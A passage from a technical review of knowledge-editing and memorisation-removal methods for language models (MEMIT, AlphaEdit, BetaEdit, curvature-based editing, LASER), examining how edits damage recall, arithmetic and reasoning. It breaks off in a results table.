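- If the fact's key is (0, 1), the update (0, 1) is enough, and the relative disturbance is 1/101, or about 0.01.
- If the key is (1, 0), the editor has to use (1, 0), and the disturbance is 100/101, or about 0.99.
- If the key is (0.6, 0.8), the best update is about (0.009, 1.243). Its disturbance is 1/(0.6²/100 + 0.8²) ≈ 1.55 before dividing by 101, and about 0.015 afterwards.

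The key (0.6, 0.8) lies partly along the heavily used direction, but changing its output causes hardly more disturbance than changing the output for (0, 1), because the update works almost entirely through the second entry. Using (0.6, 0.8) itself as the update, without accounting for KKᵀ, would cause a disturbance of 0.36, about 24 times as much. A fact can therefore be edited with little disturbance even if its key overlaps a good deal with the keys of ordinary text, as long as part of the key lies outside the heavily used direction.

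Editing two facts together can cause far more disturbance than the sum of what each edit causes alone. Suppose the output for the key (0, 1) must rise by 1 and the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) must fall by 1. Only Δ = (−3, 1) does both, and its relative disturbance is 901/101, or about 8.9. Because the two keys are close, moving their outputs in opposite directions requires a large change in the direction that ordinary text uses. If both outputs must rise by 1, the update is (1/3, 1) and the disturbance is only 0.12.

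Deletion is more flexible because it only has to move each output far enough from its old value, in whichever direction has the smallest penalty. The update (0.009, 1.243) moves both outputs by at least 1, with a penalty of 0.015. Rewriting these two facts in opposite directions has almost 600 times the penalty of deleting them.

This could help explain why washing did so little harm, even when Wang and colleagues did it with MEMIT. They gave every fact the same new ending, the end-of-text token, so many of the required changes may have pointed in the same direction, whereas CounterFact edits require many different false answers. Testing this explanation would require making both kinds of edit to the same facts in the same model, each in one batch, and comparing the drops in benchmark scores.

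### When facts outnumber directions

A key has 6,400 entries in GPT-2 XL and 16,384 in GPT-J. Once a batch contains more facts than a key has entries, one matrix cannot, in general, give every fact exactly its target output. Damage to the model increases before that point, because separating similar keys requires edits along directions the model already uses more heavily.

The MEMIT runs in the washing study cover both sides of this limit.

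| Model and facts | Facts per key entry | λ | Facts still answered | Change in benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 0.19 | 20,000 | 4.6% | +0.3 points |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 0.58 | 20,000 | 19.3% | −1.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, Wikipedia | 4.2 | 100,000 | 29.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 0.12 | 50,000 | 5.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 0.35 | 100,000 | 20.6% | −0.6 |
| GPT-J, Wikipedia | 2.5 | 100,000 | 25.4% | −1.2 |

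The two larger GPT-J runs make the cleanest comparison because they have the same λ. Between them, the number of facts per key entry rose sevenfold and passed the limit of one, but the share of facts that survived rose by only 5 points and the benchmark loss by 0.6. The fact sets also differ in other ways, but the results do not worsen sharply once facts outnumber dimensions.

One plausible reason is that facts about the same person have nearly the same key, so there are fewer distinct keys than facts. Another is that MEMIT edits several layers, each with its own matrix. A third is that a deletion counts as successful once the right answer no longer appears in the model's next ten tokens, which doesn't require an exact output. The shortage of free directions probably explains why some facts resist deletion, but it seems to set in gradually during a batch deletion.

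### How a sequence gets out of control

In sequential editing, the models collapsed after a few hundred edits even though their key vectors have thousands of dimensions, so a simple shortage of dimensions can't be the cause. Researchers have proposed several other causes.

Gu and colleagues blame the damage on overfitting. A single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL changed a fifth of the updated entries by more than 7.7%, and after 15 edits the share was 73%. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the 40% of entries with the largest relative change and sets the rest of the update to zero. It preserved over 94% of the editing performance and reduced the losses on most of their general tasks. However, these measurements show that the weights changed a lot, not that the model overfitted. Relative change is also an odd measure of importance, because even a tiny change to an entry near zero can be huge in relative terms.

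Ma and colleagues focus on the singular values of the edited matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. They prove an upper bound on how far a key would have to move to retrieve its old value after an edit, and this bound grows with the condition number. In LLaMA-2 7B, the largest singular value of the combined MEMIT updates was 7.5 after 10 edits, 23 after 100 and 935 after 200. The smallest singular value of the edited matrix hardly changed, so the matrix's condition number rose sharply.

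An upper bound only limits the worst case, though, and the condition number doesn't depend on which keys ordinary text uses. In the example with two directions, the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same singular value, but one disturbs ordinary text a hundred times as much as the other.

PRUNE, Ma and colleagues' remedy, adds up all the updates and finds which singular values of the sum exceed the largest one in the original matrix. It then shrinks the excess logarithmically. After 100 zsRE edits with MEMIT, LLaMA-2 7B stayed close to its original scores with PRUNE but scored near zero without it. The model recovered less fully when they used ROME to change the definitions of concepts. After 200 edits, PRUNE raised accuracy on a two-way inference test from zero to 46%, so the model gave valid answers again but did no better than guessing.

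Liu, Zhu and colleagues explain why the growth accelerates. They consider a simplified update that ignores KKᵀ and changes the output for a key k from v_old to v_new. The size of the weight matrix then follows

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖²

So the matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In their measurements, the squared lengths of both values increased with ‖W‖², but the new value's increased faster. Each edit therefore enlarges the matrix, which makes the new values in later edits longer, and the growth compounds. If ‖W‖² grew by 1% per edit, it would be about 145 times its original size after 500 edits.

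This feedback cannot start within a single batch, because MEMIT calculates all the new values on the unedited model before it changes any weights. That may be the main reason tens of thousands of simultaneous edits can be safer than a few hundred made one after another.

To break the loop, Liu, Zhu and colleagues rescale every new value to a fixed length that they measure on the original model. They call this norm-anchor scaling. On Llama-3-8B, the editing score collapsed after about 400 edits under MEMIT, and RECT and PRUNE did not delay this. With norm anchoring, the collapse came after 1,400 to 1,500 edits for all three. Norm anchoring changes only the length of the values, so the delay is good evidence that the feedback causes much of the damage. The feedback cannot be the only cause, because the anchored methods still collapsed.

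### Confining edits to little-used directions

AlphaEdit, a method by Fang and colleagues, restricts edits to directions in which ordinary keys have little component. The eigenvectors of KKᵀ are the directions in which ordinary keys vary independently, and AlphaEdit keeps those with eigenvalues below a small threshold, such as 0.02. A projection matrix P removes all other directions from the update, so Δ acts only on the ones kept. If ordinary keys had no component in those directions, PK would be zero, and no edit could change the output for any ordinary key.

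In the example with two directions, AlphaEdit would allow changes only to the second entry. It would edit a fact with the key (0.6, 0.8) using the update (0, 1.25), which disturbs ordinary text barely more than the best possible update. But it couldn't edit a fact with the key (1, 0), and it couldn't move the outputs for (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) in opposite directions.

The guarantee fails in practice. Liu, Liu and Li point out that KKᵀ normally has no eigenvalue of exactly zero, so the directions that AlphaEdit treats as empty are only nearly empty. Each edit therefore slightly affects how the model processes ordinary text, and over 2,000 edits this effect was often larger than MEMIT's. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that the editor estimates the empty directions from a finite sample of keys. A direction can look empty because the sample contained little text that uses it.

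AlphaEdit also keeps the same P while the number of edits to protect grows. EvoEdit (2025) updates P after every edit so that later edits avoid the directions that earlier ones used. BetaEdit recalculates P about every 1,000 edits, using the keys of earlier edits as well, and restores MEMIT's penalty on ordinary text to limit the leak.

The next table gives BetaEdit's results on CounterFact, with edits made one at a time. "Other facts" is the share of questions about unedited facts that the model answers correctly. Before editing, that share was about 22% for LLaMA-3-8B and 14% to 15% for Qwen3-4B.

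| Edits | LLaMA-3-8B: MMLU | LLaMA-3-8B: edits that hold | LLaMA-3-8B: other facts | Qwen3-4B: MMLU | Qwen3-4B: edits that hold | Qwen3-4B: other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 19.0% | 62.9% | 98.0% | 13.0% |
| 5,000 | 59.0% | 89.0% | 15.1% | 60.9% | 90.3% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 57.4% | 73.2% | 10.2% | 59.2% | 78.5% | 3.8% |

AlphaEdit had collapsed on both models by 5,000 edits, even with protection for earlier edits. MEMIT with the same protection still worked at 5,000 edits but had collapsed by 10,000. GPT-J's MMLU score stayed between 23% and 26% under BetaEdit, but that is about the level of guessing, so it could not have fallen much further.

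LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen3-4B kept nearly all of their MMLU scores through 10,000 sequential edits, far beyond the point at which the models of 2024 collapsed. But LLaMA-3-8B then failed on about half of the questions about unedited facts that it had answered correctly before editing, and Qwen3-4B failed on almost three-quarters.

The same pattern holds with norm anchoring over an even longer sequence of edits. After all 20,877 CounterFact edits, Llama-3-8B kept most of its GLUE performance, with a noticeable decline only on a paraphrase task. But on questions about similar, unedited subjects, where random guessing would score 50%, it preferred the right answer only 60.4% of the time, down from 89.8% before editing.

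These results suggest that the damage concentrates on facts whose keys resemble the edited ones. They don't show that an editor can damage facts and spare reasoning, because MMLU also largely tests factual knowledge. Neither paper's general benchmarks include multi-step mathematics, so they could have missed a loss in long reasoning.

Liu, Liu and Li also offer a theorem to explain why protecting earlier edits preserves general abilities. If the updates don't oppose one another, protection makes the combined change to the weights smaller. But a smaller change can still disturb ordinary text more. In the two-direction example, if both outputs must rise by 1 and the facts are edited one after the other, the combined update is about (0.002, 1.249) without protection for the first fact. With full protection it is (0.333, 1), which is shorter but disturbs ordinary text about eight times as much.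 The experiments show that protection works, but the theorem explains only part of why. Breaking the feedback between weights and values may be another part of the explanation.

### What the constraints protect

MEMIT, AlphaEdit and BetaEdit protect outputs on a sample of ordinary text, while RECT, PRUNE and norm anchoring limit the size of the updates or of the values they write. None of these methods specifically targets reasoning. If an edited model still reasons well, the editor left enough of the original computation undisturbed, but there are several possible explanations for this.

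If the direction version of the separability hypothesis is right, reasoning uses directions that are common in ordinary text and individual facts use rarer ones, so an editor that avoids the common directions would spare reasoning. The component and layer versions are also consistent with reasoning being spared, because these methods leave attention untouched and change the MLPs of only a few layers. Liu, Liu and Li, for instance, edited five of LLaMA-3-8B's 32 layers.

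The results are equally compatible with the view that facts and reasoning are thoroughly mixed. The key (0.6, 0.8) had a large component in the heavily used direction, yet the editor could still change its output with little effect on other outputs. More generally, an update that barely alters the outputs for ordinary text preserves everything the model does with that text, including recall of common facts. The methods separate what is frequent from what is rare, so reasoning may survive simply because ordinary text constantly requires it.

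An experiment could distinguish how often a direction is used from what it is used for. It would estimate KKᵀ once from worked solutions to mathematics problems and once from an equally large sample of factual statements, then delete the same list of other facts under each constraint. If reasoning has its own directions, protecting the mathematics keys should hardly hinder the deletion, while protecting the factual keys should make it harder. The case for separate directions would be weak if both constraints hindered the deletion equally and each preserved mathematics and unlisted facts about as well as the other.

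## Removing weight directions that few inputs use

Reasoning may survive editing only because ordinary text constantly needs it. One way to test this is to remove the weight directions that few inputs use, without targeting particular facts. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They worked mainly on OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and wanted to stop it from reciting text it had memorised word for word. The edit also lowered its scores on factual recall and arithmetic, but hardly affected its scores on logical puzzles.

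### Curvature for one text and for many

Training adjusts a model's weights to minimise its loss, which is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability. Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. In a flat direction, the weights can move a long way with little effect on the loss.

Earlier studies had found high curvature for individual memorised examples, since even a slight change to the relevant weights can stop a model from reciting a text exactly. But when curvature is averaged over many texts, directions that matter to only one text come out flatter than directions that many texts share. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised text and zero for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The first is a hundred times sharper for its own text,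 but its average is only 0.1, a tenth of the second's. Merullo and colleagues write that such idiosyncratic directions largely cancel out in the average. "Diluted" would be more accurate, because the curvature they measure is never negative and so cannot cancel.

A low average therefore shows only that few texts depend on a direction. The direction could hold a memorised software licence, an obscure fact or a rarely needed step in subtraction.

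Calculating the full curvature of a large model is impossible in practice. A matrix with 10 million weights would need a table of 10¹⁴ entries, one for each pair of weights. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). For each matrix W, they run about 20 million tokens of text through the model and record two vectors at every position. One is the input a to W, and the other is the gradient g, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each entry of W's output. They then average the products:

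A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]

To see how these two matrices give the curvature, change W by a small matrix Δ. The loss at one position changes by about gᵀΔa, and the average square of this change measures the curvature along Δ. Now choose Δ = uvᵀ, where v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, and both have length 1. If a and g are independent, then

E[(gᵀu)²(vᵀa)²] ≈ E[(gᵀu)²] · E[(vᵀa)²] = λμ

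So a direction is sharp if ordinary text often produces inputs along v and the model's predictions depend heavily on outputs along u. *AI Engram* (2026) notes that K-FAC assumes inputs and gradients are independent and ignores interactions between layers. If G weights all output directions equally, the curvature reduces to a norm weighted by the input covariance. Up to a constant, this is ‖ΔK‖², the disturbance to ordinary text that LAW limits. K-FAC therefore extends the measure behind MEMIT and LAW to account for how later layers use the output.

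### Which directions the edit removes

The edit first rewrites W in terms of the two sets of eigenvectors:

C = U_Gᵀ W U_A

The columns of U_G and U_A are the eigenvectors of G and A, and Cᵢⱼ is the coefficient of uᵢvⱼᵀ in W. Merullo and colleagues rank all pairs by λᵢμⱼ and keep the highest-ranked ones until their products add up to a chosen share of the total. They set every other entry of C to zero and rotate the matrix back.

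For example, if G has eigenvalues 9 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the four products are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. The largest product makes up 72% of the total curvature, so a threshold of 60% keeps that component and removes the other three.

The ranking ignores the size of Cᵢⱼ. For a small change, removing a component should raise the loss by about ½Cᵢⱼ²λᵢμⱼ, so a flat direction with a large entry may matter more than a sharp one with a small entry. The edit could therefore discard components that the model relies on heavily.

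In OLMo-2 7B, the researchers applied the 60% threshold to layers 23, 24 and 25 of 32. They edited the gate and up projections, the two input-side matrices of each MLP, which together replace the first matrix in an older MLP. The curvature edit changes the layer's keys, whereas LAW and MEMIT change the values that the layer returns for those keys.

### From logic puzzles to recited text

A training sequence counted as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens, could produce the next 48 exactly. The researchers also tested whether the model could supply the last eight tokens of famous quotations. They compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, a method by Sakarvadia and colleagues that learns which individual MLP weights to switch off. BalancedSubnet raises the loss on a list of memorised sequences while keeping it low on other text.

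After the curvature edit, OLMo-2 7B's scores were 95–106% of their original values on logical reasoning, 93–99% on open-book questions, 74–86% on closed-book questions, 66–74% on mathematics and only 3–16% on memorised text. The table lists some of the underlying scores.

| Test | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Bench Hard | 49.9% | 47.5% | 46.3% |
| TriviaQA, passage supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
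| TriviaQA, closed-book | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA, closed-book | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% | 22.6% |
| Memorised training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Memorised quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet suppressed the kind of text it had trained on but left 60% of the quotations. The curvature edit suppressed both without using a list of sequences to forget. A simpler edit, which removed the smallest singular values from the MLP matrices of a single layer, did about as well on the 7B model, leaving 3.0% of the training text and 17.5% of the quotations at a perplexity of 22.5. On the 1B version of OLMo-2, however, the curvature edit was clearly better on quotations.

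On a set of 26 relations, the edit changed accuracy by only a few points for the most common ones, such as a country's largest city, but cut it by 78% of its original value for the CEOs of companies. The ordering by frequency is approximate, because Merullo and colleagues inferred it from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data. Still, we should expect removing rarely used directions to harm rare facts most. The edit seems to largely spare common facts, as it does logical reasoning.

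The 106% figure comes from a set of 250 Boolean expressions, on which the score rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, a gain of 12 questions that is small enough to be chance. The paper's example of improved Boolean reasoning isn't convincing either. Asked to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", the edited model correctly answered "False", but along the way it claimed that "False or not (True)" is true. The unedited model made the same mistake but happened to combine it with the rest of the expression in a way that gave the wrong answer.

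The edit raised the 7B model's perplexity by 20%, to 22.8, leaving it hardly better at predicting ordinary text than the unedited 1B model, which scored 23.2. The logarithm of perplexity rose by 0.18, compared with 0.09 and 0.11 for the two models from which LAW erased Wikipedia facts, although the texts and models differ. The edited model's reasoning survived, but it became noticeably worse at its basic task of predicting text.

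The researchers chose which layers to edit by testing many combinations on half of their 1,000 memorised training sequences. The search balanced suppressing memorised text against preserving overall performance, so the results apply to the best layers they found, not to MLP layers in general. The researchers do not claim to have fully removed any memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

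### Are recall and arithmetic merely more fragile?

Any moderate damage might have produced the same ranking, because recall and arithmetic need exact answers and other tasks leave more room for error. TriviaQA is a good test of this explanation because the model has to write out an answer with or without a supporting passage, and the unedited model scored similarly in both cases (76.0% with the passage and 78.0% without it). The edit lowered the score by 4.0 points with the passage and 13.2 points without it. Neither the initial difficulty nor the answer format explains this gap, though copying from a passage may still be harder to disrupt than recall. MEMIT damaged the use of passages much more. After 107 edits, Llama-2-7B lost two-thirds of its score on a test with supplied passages.

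BalancedSubnet, a second check, raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did but lowered scores by only 1.4 points on closed-book TriviaQA and 6.5 on GSM8K, compared with 13.2 and 22.8 for the curvature edit. So an edit can raise perplexity this much and leave recall mostly intact. But the two edits may have distributed the damage differently. BalancedSubnet made the model write strings such as "measure measure measure" when it recognised memorised text, so a few ruined passages could account for much of the higher perplexity. The model's top ten predictions for each token also stayed closer to the original model's after BalancedSubnet, scoring 0.97 on a measure of agreement, compared with 0.91 after the curvature edit.

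The third piece of evidence comes from the unedited model, so fragility can't explain it. Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly inputs from different tasks activated the sharp and flat directions in the layers they planned to edit. Simple arithmetic problems and closed-book questions relied relatively more on the flat directions, while open-book questions and Boolean expressions relied relatively more on the sharp ones. This ordering roughly matched how much performance each task lost after the edit.

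Together, these comparisons suggest that fragility alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. However, they lack the obvious control, an edit that removes randomly chosen components from the same three layers until perplexity reaches 22.8.

The study also lacks the reverse dissociation, an edit that harms logical reasoning and spares recall. BalancedSubnet left a lower average score than the curvature edit on Big-Bench Hard and a higher score on TriviaQA, but its largest losses on Big-Bench Hard were in judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, choosing the right order of adjectives, counting objects and sorting words. On logical deductions about seven objects, BalancedSubnet raised the score from 32.8% to 36.0%, while the curvature edit lowered it to 30.4%.

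### Why arithmetic falls with facts

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model followed the same plan as the original, in the same words, and correctly found 80 sheep in Charleston and 160 in Toulouse, but it then wrote that 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 instead of 260. Not every solution stayed this close to the original, but the other scores also suggest that the edit harmed calculation. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the mathematics score fell by a third, while the computer science score did not fall.

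Most of the loss on Big-Bench Hard has the same source. Three of its 27 tasks account for about three-quarters of the drop in the average:

- object counting, which fell from 62.4% to 39.6%
- multi-step arithmetic, which fell from 29.2% to 11.6%
- working out whether a series of steps leads back to the start, which fell from 70.8% to 62.4%

The other 24 tasks lost an average of 0.7 points.

This conflicts with the washing study's definition of reasoning, which covers both answering from a passage and doing mathematics. The curvature edit badly damaged mathematics but largely preserved answering from a passage. GSM8K could not have shown a similar loss in the washed models because their scores were too close to zero before washing.

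In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) offer a likely explanation for why arithmetic behaves like factual recall. They studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components mattered, they replaced each one's activity, one at a time, with its activity on a different problem and checked how the answer changed. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where middle and late MLP layers then raised the probability of the right answer.

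About 200 neurons per layer in Llama3-8B, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for most of this arithmetic. Many responded to a simple numerical pattern. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of numbers in that range. Others responded to an even first number, or to a number within a certain range. Many neurons together raise the probability of 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, though no single neuron stores that answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and their sorting procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one recognisable pattern.

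Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 points from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. These neurons work much like the memory cells that Geva and colleagues described. A numerical pattern triggers them, and they output likely answers. Each neuron is useful for only a small fraction of ordinary text, so its weight directions should look flat on average. Removing some of these directions would weaken support for the right answer, and the model could give a nearby wrong number instead.

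Other research suggests that models also have more general mechanisms for arithmetic. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months. It uses the same base-10 addition as in other tasks, representing numbers by their position in repeating cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10.

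The curvature edit could still damage a general mechanism like this. The mechanism may handle every kind of addition but be inactive on most tokens of ordinary text, which would make its directions flat. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the flat directions might hold precise and sophisticated structure rather than memorised patterns. Their results can't distinguish between these possibilities, so the loss of arithmetic does not show that the model had memorised it.

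*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that removing arithmetic neurons ruins arithmetic but does comparatively little harm to many other abilities. If factual recall is one of those abilities, arithmetic and facts can also be separated from each other. Few inputs would depend on any one component of either, but the two would not share a mechanism.

### When removing components raises a score

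Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) reported in *The Truth is in There* that removing parts of a weight matrix can make a model more accurate. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), splits a matrix into components ordered by singular value and deletes those with the smallest values, sometimes 99% of all components. The largest gains came from MLP matrices in the later layers. Applying LASER to one matrix raised GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact questions from 13.1% to 24.0%, while its perplexity on its training data rose from 4.8 to at most 5.0.

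The gains were largest for facts that appear rarely in the training data, whereas the curvature edit harmed rare facts most. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose their edits. Sharma and colleagues searched for the best edit for each model and task separately, using a fifth of the questions, and tested it on the rest. Their results show that some deletion helps with a given task, but the same deletion could still harm others. Merullo and colleagues applied one edit to every task. The two methods also rank components differently, because a singular value measures how strongly the matrix responds to a direction, regardless of how often text uses it.

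Sharma and colleagues found that when GPT-J answered wrongly before the edit, it often gave a common word such as "the" or "of". The small components on their own produced either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language when the question asked for someone's mother tongue. Deleting them let the model answer with a weakly stored fact. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) gives a similar account, in which late MLP layers supply words that often follow the preceding one, and weakening those layers lets the model use the rest of the prompt.

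The paper's subtitle mentions improved reasoning, but most of its tests measure knowledge or classification. In the clearest reasoning test, the model judges whether one statement about people's beliefs follows from another. LASER raised Llama 2's score on this test from 44.8% to 63.4%, but it may have changed which answer the model tended to give without improving its logic. The test has only two possible answers, and two unrelated models, RoBERTa and GPT-J, both scored exactly 37.1% before editing, probably because both gave the same answer every time. Always giving the other answer would score 62.9%, almost what Llama 2 reached.

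A follow-up, *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026), uses the idea for compression. Its method, Tensor LASER, usually cuts the middle layers most and keeps more of the late layers, although Sharma and colleagues had found that deletion helped in the late layers.

### Tests with exact curvature

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the curvature experiment on networks small enough to calculate each layer's curvature without K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorising. When they kept just the 45 sharpest directions of the first layer, the classifier was almost as accurate as before on photographs but recognised less than 30% of the noise images. In the last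 layer, they could not separate the two kinds of image this way, however many directions they kept. The separation in the first layer therefore was not created by K-FAC's approximations, but whether it appears depends strongly on the layer.

Single memories were harder to isolate. Removing the nine sharpest directions for one noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%. Doing the same for one photograph lowered accuracy on new photographs only from 84.3% to 83.1%. Memorised items apparently share directions, so removing one damages others. Editing thousands of facts similarly damaged a model's recall of facts that nobody had edited.

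The choice of data for measuring curvature also mattered. In a second experiment, where a tenth of the photographs had wrong labels, the separation was clearer when Bernstein and colleagues measured curvature only on correctly labelled ones. This suggests a test of why arithmetic suffers in language models. One could measure A and G again on text with far more calculations and repeat the edit at the same perplexity. If arithmetic survived, it would have been lost earlier because calculations were rare in the sample, not because arithmetic depends on memorised content.

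Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers to infer a hidden linear rule from a series of number pairs and apply it to a new number. The models first became good at unfamiliar rules, then got worse at them as they memorised the limited set of rules in their training data. Removing flat directions from the MLP layer in the second of three blocks undid about half of this decline but made the models worse at the memorised rules. The same edit to the attention layer in that block made the models worse at both kinds of rule. This fits the idea that MLP layers hold much of what a transformer memorises, but the researchers warn that the pattern may change qualitatively in larger models.

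## Where recall and reasoning run inside ordinary transformers

Deleting or editing weights shows what a model loses, but the component version of the separability hypothesis (facts in MLP layers, reasoning in attention) and the layer version (facts and reasoning in separate layers) are also claims about undamaged models. Researchers have tested such claims by training small transformers on artificial tasks, switching off parts of pretrained models, and recording a model's activity without interfering, though recording alone can show only correlations.

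### Word associations in a two-layer transformer

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti designed a task that combines recalling a memorised association with looking back through the text. One character, the trigger, recurs throughout each training sequence, followed half the time by the correct answer, a character such as "k", and half the time by a noise token. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model must predict what comes next. The correct answer differs between sequences, so the model can find it only by checking what followed the trigger earlier. Because the noise token is always the same, the weights can store its link to the trigger, like the link between "in" and "the".

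The trained two-layer transformer predicted the noise token about half the time, as in its training data. When the researchers removed the second layer's MLP, the model predicted the correct character with a probability of about 0.98. The second attention layer attended to positions where the correct character had followed the trigger, and not to those where noise had. This is causal evidence, in a very small model, that the MLP stored the association with the noise token and attention retrieved the correct character from earlier in the context.

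The explanation lies in the noise in the gradient, which training estimates from a limited number of examples, m. At the end of the sequence, the MLP receives a vector that always contains the trigger, so every noisy example pushes it towards the same association. Attention starts by averaging over the whole sequence, where the trigger is only one of N possible tokens. Let α be the probability of noise and T the length of the sequence. Chen, Bruna and Bietti calculate how strongly each part of a simplified one-layer model favours the noise token after a single training step. Leaving out learning rates and logarithmic factors, the results are

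MLP: α, with an error of order 1/√m

attention: α/N, with an error of order √((1/(TN) + 1/N²)/m) + 1/m

With α = 0.5 and N = 1,000, the MLP's signal is 0.5, which exceeds 1/√m after about four examples. Attention's signal is 0.0005, which is smaller than the 1/m term alone until m reaches 2,000. The MLP therefore learns the association first. A second theorem, which assumes unlimited examples, shows that the next step steers attention towards the right character and away from the noise.

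The division of labour comes from the speed of learning and is not necessary. When the researchers trained a model without MLPs, one attention matrix stored both kinds of information, with the noise association in directions with small singular values. Removing those directions left clean predictions. This resembles the direction version of separability, within a single matrix.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti then applied LASER, which deletes the small singular-value components of a matrix, to MLP weights in the pretrained model Pythia-1B. After "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 0.499 to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose from 0.079 to 0.300. On 100 sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" rose from 2.3 to 12.3. During training, Pythia had learned to predict "the" within about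 10 steps but could pick the correct name only after about 2,000. The two abilities appeared in the same order in the artificial task.

These ablations also provide causal evidence, but they do not show that MLPs store facts. Chen, Bruna and Bietti count "Madrid is in Spain" as reasoning, because the model has to combine the subject with the relation. Truncating the MLP made this fact easier to recall, so the deleted components held the phrase "in the" rather than the fact. On GSM8K, truncation raised Phi-3's score from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. But with the usual eight examples, all three models tested did slightly worse, and Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 56.0% to 53.8%.

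### Facts in the embeddings

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose a different role for the MLP. They trained one-layer transformers to memorise random facts about N subjects, each with R relations such as birthplace or occupation. They focused on embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer.

If the embeddings are fixed random vectors, the attention or MLP weights must store all NR facts. If training can adjust the embeddings, a subject's embedding can be a sum of vectors for all its answers, such as London, physicist and English. The MLP then only has to select the part that answers the question. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that an embedding dimension proportional to R log N is enough. The facts still take about as many parameters in total, but those parameters are in the embedding table.

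Gradient descent found this kind of solution. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, or 65,536 facts, an embedding length of 128 was enough for perfect recall, while models with frozen random embeddings needed 512. The researchers then froze a trained model, invented new facts, and wrote them into the subjects' embeddings. The old MLP answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts without retraining, which a table of the old facts could not have done. When the embeddings were too short, 78–84% of the errors, compared with 0.37% expected by chance, gave the right subject's answer to the wrong question, such as a birthplace instead of an occupation.

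These experiments establish the mechanism causally in toy models, but Ravfogel and colleagues have only correlational evidence from pretrained ones. They fitted linear probes, which are simple maps that predict a fact directly from the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name. On a public set of facts that the models knew, the best layer's probe ranked the right answer first 53–55% of the time in three models, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer. This shows that the hidden state contains the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

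MLPs in a large model can act as both stores and selectors. A name like "James Gobbo" spans several tokens and has no embedding of its own, so earlier layers have to assemble its facts, possibly from MLP memories. Later MLPs could then select among those facts. If LAW's edits partly damaged selection, they would have suppressed facts without erasing them, and could have harmed recall of unlisted facts that use the same selector.

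The theory also links recall to reasoning that chains facts. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in a single pass, a model needs either an MLP whose width grows with NR or embeddings whose length grows with Rᵏ, where R is the number of relations and k is the number of steps. For 10 relations and three steps, Rᵏ is 1,000. If the model writes down each intermediate name, one layer is enough, because it can use the same selector at every step. Damage to that selector would harm both recall and this kind of reasoning.

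### Switching off recall and reasoning components

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) reports the double dissociation that the washing experiments lacked. The researchers recorded the activity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 30 recall prompts, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 reasoning prompts. Some reasoning prompts supplied facts to combine, and others were linguistics puzzles in which the model had to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. The researchers then identified the layers, MLP neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that responded differently to the two sets of prompts, and disabled them.

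| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall-specialised | −15% | −2% |
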